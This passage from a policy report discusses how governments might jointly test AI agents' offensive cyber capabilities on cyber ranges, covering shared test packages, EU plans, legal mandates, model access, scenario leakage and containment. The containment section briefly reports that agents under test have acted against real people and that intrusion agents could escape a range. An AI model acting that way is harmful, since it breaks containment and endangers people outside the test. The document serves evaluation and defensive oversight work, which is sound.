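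**Running the same package at each site** is the only design that measures the site effect. The package would contain the scenario file, exact machine images, the agent's software and settings, the scoring rules, and a procedure for resetting the range. Each site would first run a scripted attack that is known to work. If the script failed, or took much longer than elsewhere, the engineers would fix the range before running any agents. They would then run the reference agents, and then the model the governments wanted to assess.

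Parts of this already exist. The joint exercise provides a common baseline for small tasks, but it doesn't estimate how much the site affects the results. EDL-FG can describe the network and events if the partners add the software versions, delays and starting state it leaves unspecified. ACTING's collectors and central aggregator could gather the results.

The scoring software that Christou and colleagues describe would need some changes, because it was designed for human trainees. The collectors would have to match each action to a numbered run, a model version and a token count instead of a trainee. The partners would also need to lock the scoring rules.

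**Inspecting another government's records** is the cheapest design, and an ally can do it without a range of its own. Three countries took part in the joint exercise's cyber tests in much this way. Inspectors can find cheating, missing files and runs that ended early for technical reasons. For instance, EconoTimes reports that an infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy. An inspector who could confirm this from the logs would know AISI was right to leave the run out.

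Inspectors can check only what was recorded, and their review doesn't produce a second measurement. They may also miss things in very long logs. The joint exercise used language models to scan its transcripts, and the analysts expected the scans to raise false alarms and miss some cases. Inspectors could strengthen the check by choosing a few runs at random and watching the host repeat them.

The designs work well together. Two or three governments could run the same package to measure how much their sites differ, then share one of those sites when they need results on a new model within days. They should exchange full records in both cases. If the teams' results agree on the shared range but the package's scores still differ between sites, the ranges are the likely cause.

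### What has the EU proposed?

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, is the closest thing to a proposal. It includes both a testing platform that would use cyber ranges and a separate body that would evaluate AI models, but it doesn't connect the two.

The EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) are to organise the testing platform by the end of 2026. Public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure would use it to test how well AI performs tasks such as finding flaws and responding to incidents. The Commission wants to adapt existing ranges and build new ones only for sectors that have none. Companies could pledge their own environments and might receive aggregated findings in return. The JRC could upgrade a platform it already manages.

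This platform is very close to a federation of ranges for testing AI, but the Commission limits it to testing whether AI tools suit defensive tasks. The Commission says the platform is not meant to evaluate general-purpose models for compliance with the AI Act, and argues that the two kinds of test require different skills and resources.

The Commission is partly right, since a hospital choosing a tool wants to know whether it finds flaws without disrupting patient care, while a regulator wants to know how much damage a model could do. But both kinds of test need a realistic network, reliable resets and good logs. A range that can test an AI defender already has most of what it needs to test an AI attacker, so bodies with separate mandates could share one.

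The platform's rules are a bigger obstacle to comparison. Participants will bring their own model access keys and tools and be responsible for their own testing methods, and ENISA will then aggregate the outcomes. This is a sensible way to let many organisations experiment quickly, but if one participant gives an agent 5 million tokens and another gives it 100 million, the average of their results is a poor measure of the agent's ability. ENISA could fix this with little extra work by asking each participant to run one standard package alongside its own tests.

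The model evaluation body is due in 2027. The Commission will issue a call for this EU capacity, which must cover cybersecurity. The body would assess systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, and check whether developers' safeguards work. A common intrusion test needs this mandate, but the plan doesn't assign any ranges to the body.

*Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the AI Office has set up a consortium to help it standardise evaluations of offensive cyber capability. The members are two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, and LNE, France's national measurement laboratory. Capgemini will build evaluation tools and carry out assessments on demand. LNE's involvement is promising because measurement laboratories routinely check one another by measuring the same reference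 object. Running a fixed reference agent on each cyber range would allow the same kind of check, but Woollacott doesn't mention ranges or tests at several sites.

Other bodies are further from a common range test. The Commission plans to promote cooperation on model evaluation in the G7 and regards the international network that AISI coordinates as an important place to develop common methods. It also plans more exchanges with NATO on frontier AI risks, including through a future NATO centre of excellence on AI. The European Defence Agency is to join a working group on the risks of using frontier models in defence systems. None of these plans includes running the same agent on several countries' ranges.

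As of 24 November, the European Commission's web page summarising the *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* still described the testing platform as yet to be established.

### Who may run the tests?

A military range's owners may have the right equipment but no authority to use it on commercial AI models. The PESCO federation's mandate covers training, exercises and cyber research and development. PESCO also mentions testing and experimentation, and lists AI among the technologies that members might develop together. This wording could allow AI tests, but it doesn't task anyone with assessing a company's model. All eight members would have to agree to add that task.

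A civilian institute could rent time on a range as an ordinary customer and run an AI intrusion test under its own mandate, so the armed forces may not need to take part. The Open Cyber Range in Estonia, for example, already lets companies test products. The target could be an invented company, so the test would reveal nothing about military networks.

The AI Act gives the EU's AI Office a much stronger mandate. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols, including adversarial testing. According to the European Commission, the Office has had the power since 2 August 2026 to request access to these models and evaluate them. If a developer breaks the rules on systemic risk, the Office can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or ask it to withdraw the model. The Act also allows the Commission to appoint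 independent experts to carry out evaluations, who could in principle use a national range.

The accompanying Code of Practice adds a second route. Developers that follow it use qualified outside evaluators to test their models, and they pass any available reports to the AI Office. The Commission intends to propose criteria for these evaluators and could include a requirement for evidence of comparability, such as results from a standard package and reference agent. This would probably spread a common test faster than an agreement between defence ministries.

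These powers are new. The EU's AI rules faced their first enforcement test in October, over incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It is too early to know how readily the Commission will demand access to a model or how long a developer could delay it.

### Developers still control most access

Most governments can't test a closed model unless its developer agrees. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, but the framework is voluntary. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the EU as dependent on US models. The Commission complains that developers outside Europe often decide who gets access and don't explain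 how they decide.

Unequal access to a model damages a common test as much as no access does. A partner that received only the public version, with its safeguards on, would in effect be testing a different agent. The reference agent couldn't correct for this, because the restriction would affect only the closed model.

The Commission and ENISA plan to publish a blueprint for access to models with advanced cyber abilities by the end of 2026. It will suggest criteria for deciding which European organisations should get access, and set out what to do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws it. But the blueprint will be guidance, so it won't oblige developers to do anything. It is also mainly for organisations that want to use the models for defence.

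The choice of design can make it easier to get access to models. A developer reluctant to give an unrestricted model to six governments might give it to one trusted host, while the others inspect the records. Governments don't need permission to test open-weight models, so they could start with those and learn how much their sites differ before negotiating for access to other models.

### Would the scenario leak?

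If a scenario or its solution gets into a model's training data, the model's later scores will partly measure memory. Giving the package to several governments increases this risk. Testing a closed model also increases it, because the agent normally sends everything it reads on the range to servers run by the developer or a cloud company. The governments would need a contract that bars the developer from training on that data.

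Governments could also keep some versions of the scenario secret. Engineers could change the addresses, passwords, file names and route through the network, and use a fresh version for important tests. These changes may make the scenario easier or harder, and a reference agent can help measure the difference. Its weights are fixed, so it can't have learned a scenario written after its training ended. If a new model does far better than the reference agents on the old version but only slightly better on the fresh one, it has probably seen the old one.

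Governments could publish old versions once they stop using them for scores, so that outsiders can check the tests.

### Would the range stay hard enough?

Models may solve a range before governments agree on how to use it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete at 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would double two or three times if partners spent a year on approvals, and newer models have improved faster than that.

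Once every strong model succeeds every time, success rates can't rank them. Time and cost can still distinguish them, as they did for the two Astra models on Zero Energy. A lower token budget would also make the range harder again, but the test would be less realistic.

Governments should therefore keep the package format, scoring rules and reference agents fixed, and replace the networks over time. A federation could help if its members took turns building new networks for the others to run. An old range that strong models always solve would still be useful for checking new sites, by running weaker reference agents on it.

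### Would more sites mean more escapes?

Every site that runs an intrusion agent is another place where an attack can escape. The package design avoids links between ranges, but each site still needs its own containment, which a small institute may find difficult. Even AISI, with its experience, has had agents act against real people.

Stricter containment can also change the scores. If one site lets agents download software and another doesn't, agents will probably score lower at the second. The difference would depend on the agent, because some can write a missing tool themselves.

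The partners could solve both problems by putting copies of the documentation and software that an attacker would need inside the package, and disconnecting every site from the internet. For a closed model, each site would still need one tightly controlled connection to the developer's servers. An open-weight reference agent can run with no outside connection, so a new site could use it to prove that its containment works before receiving anything more capable.
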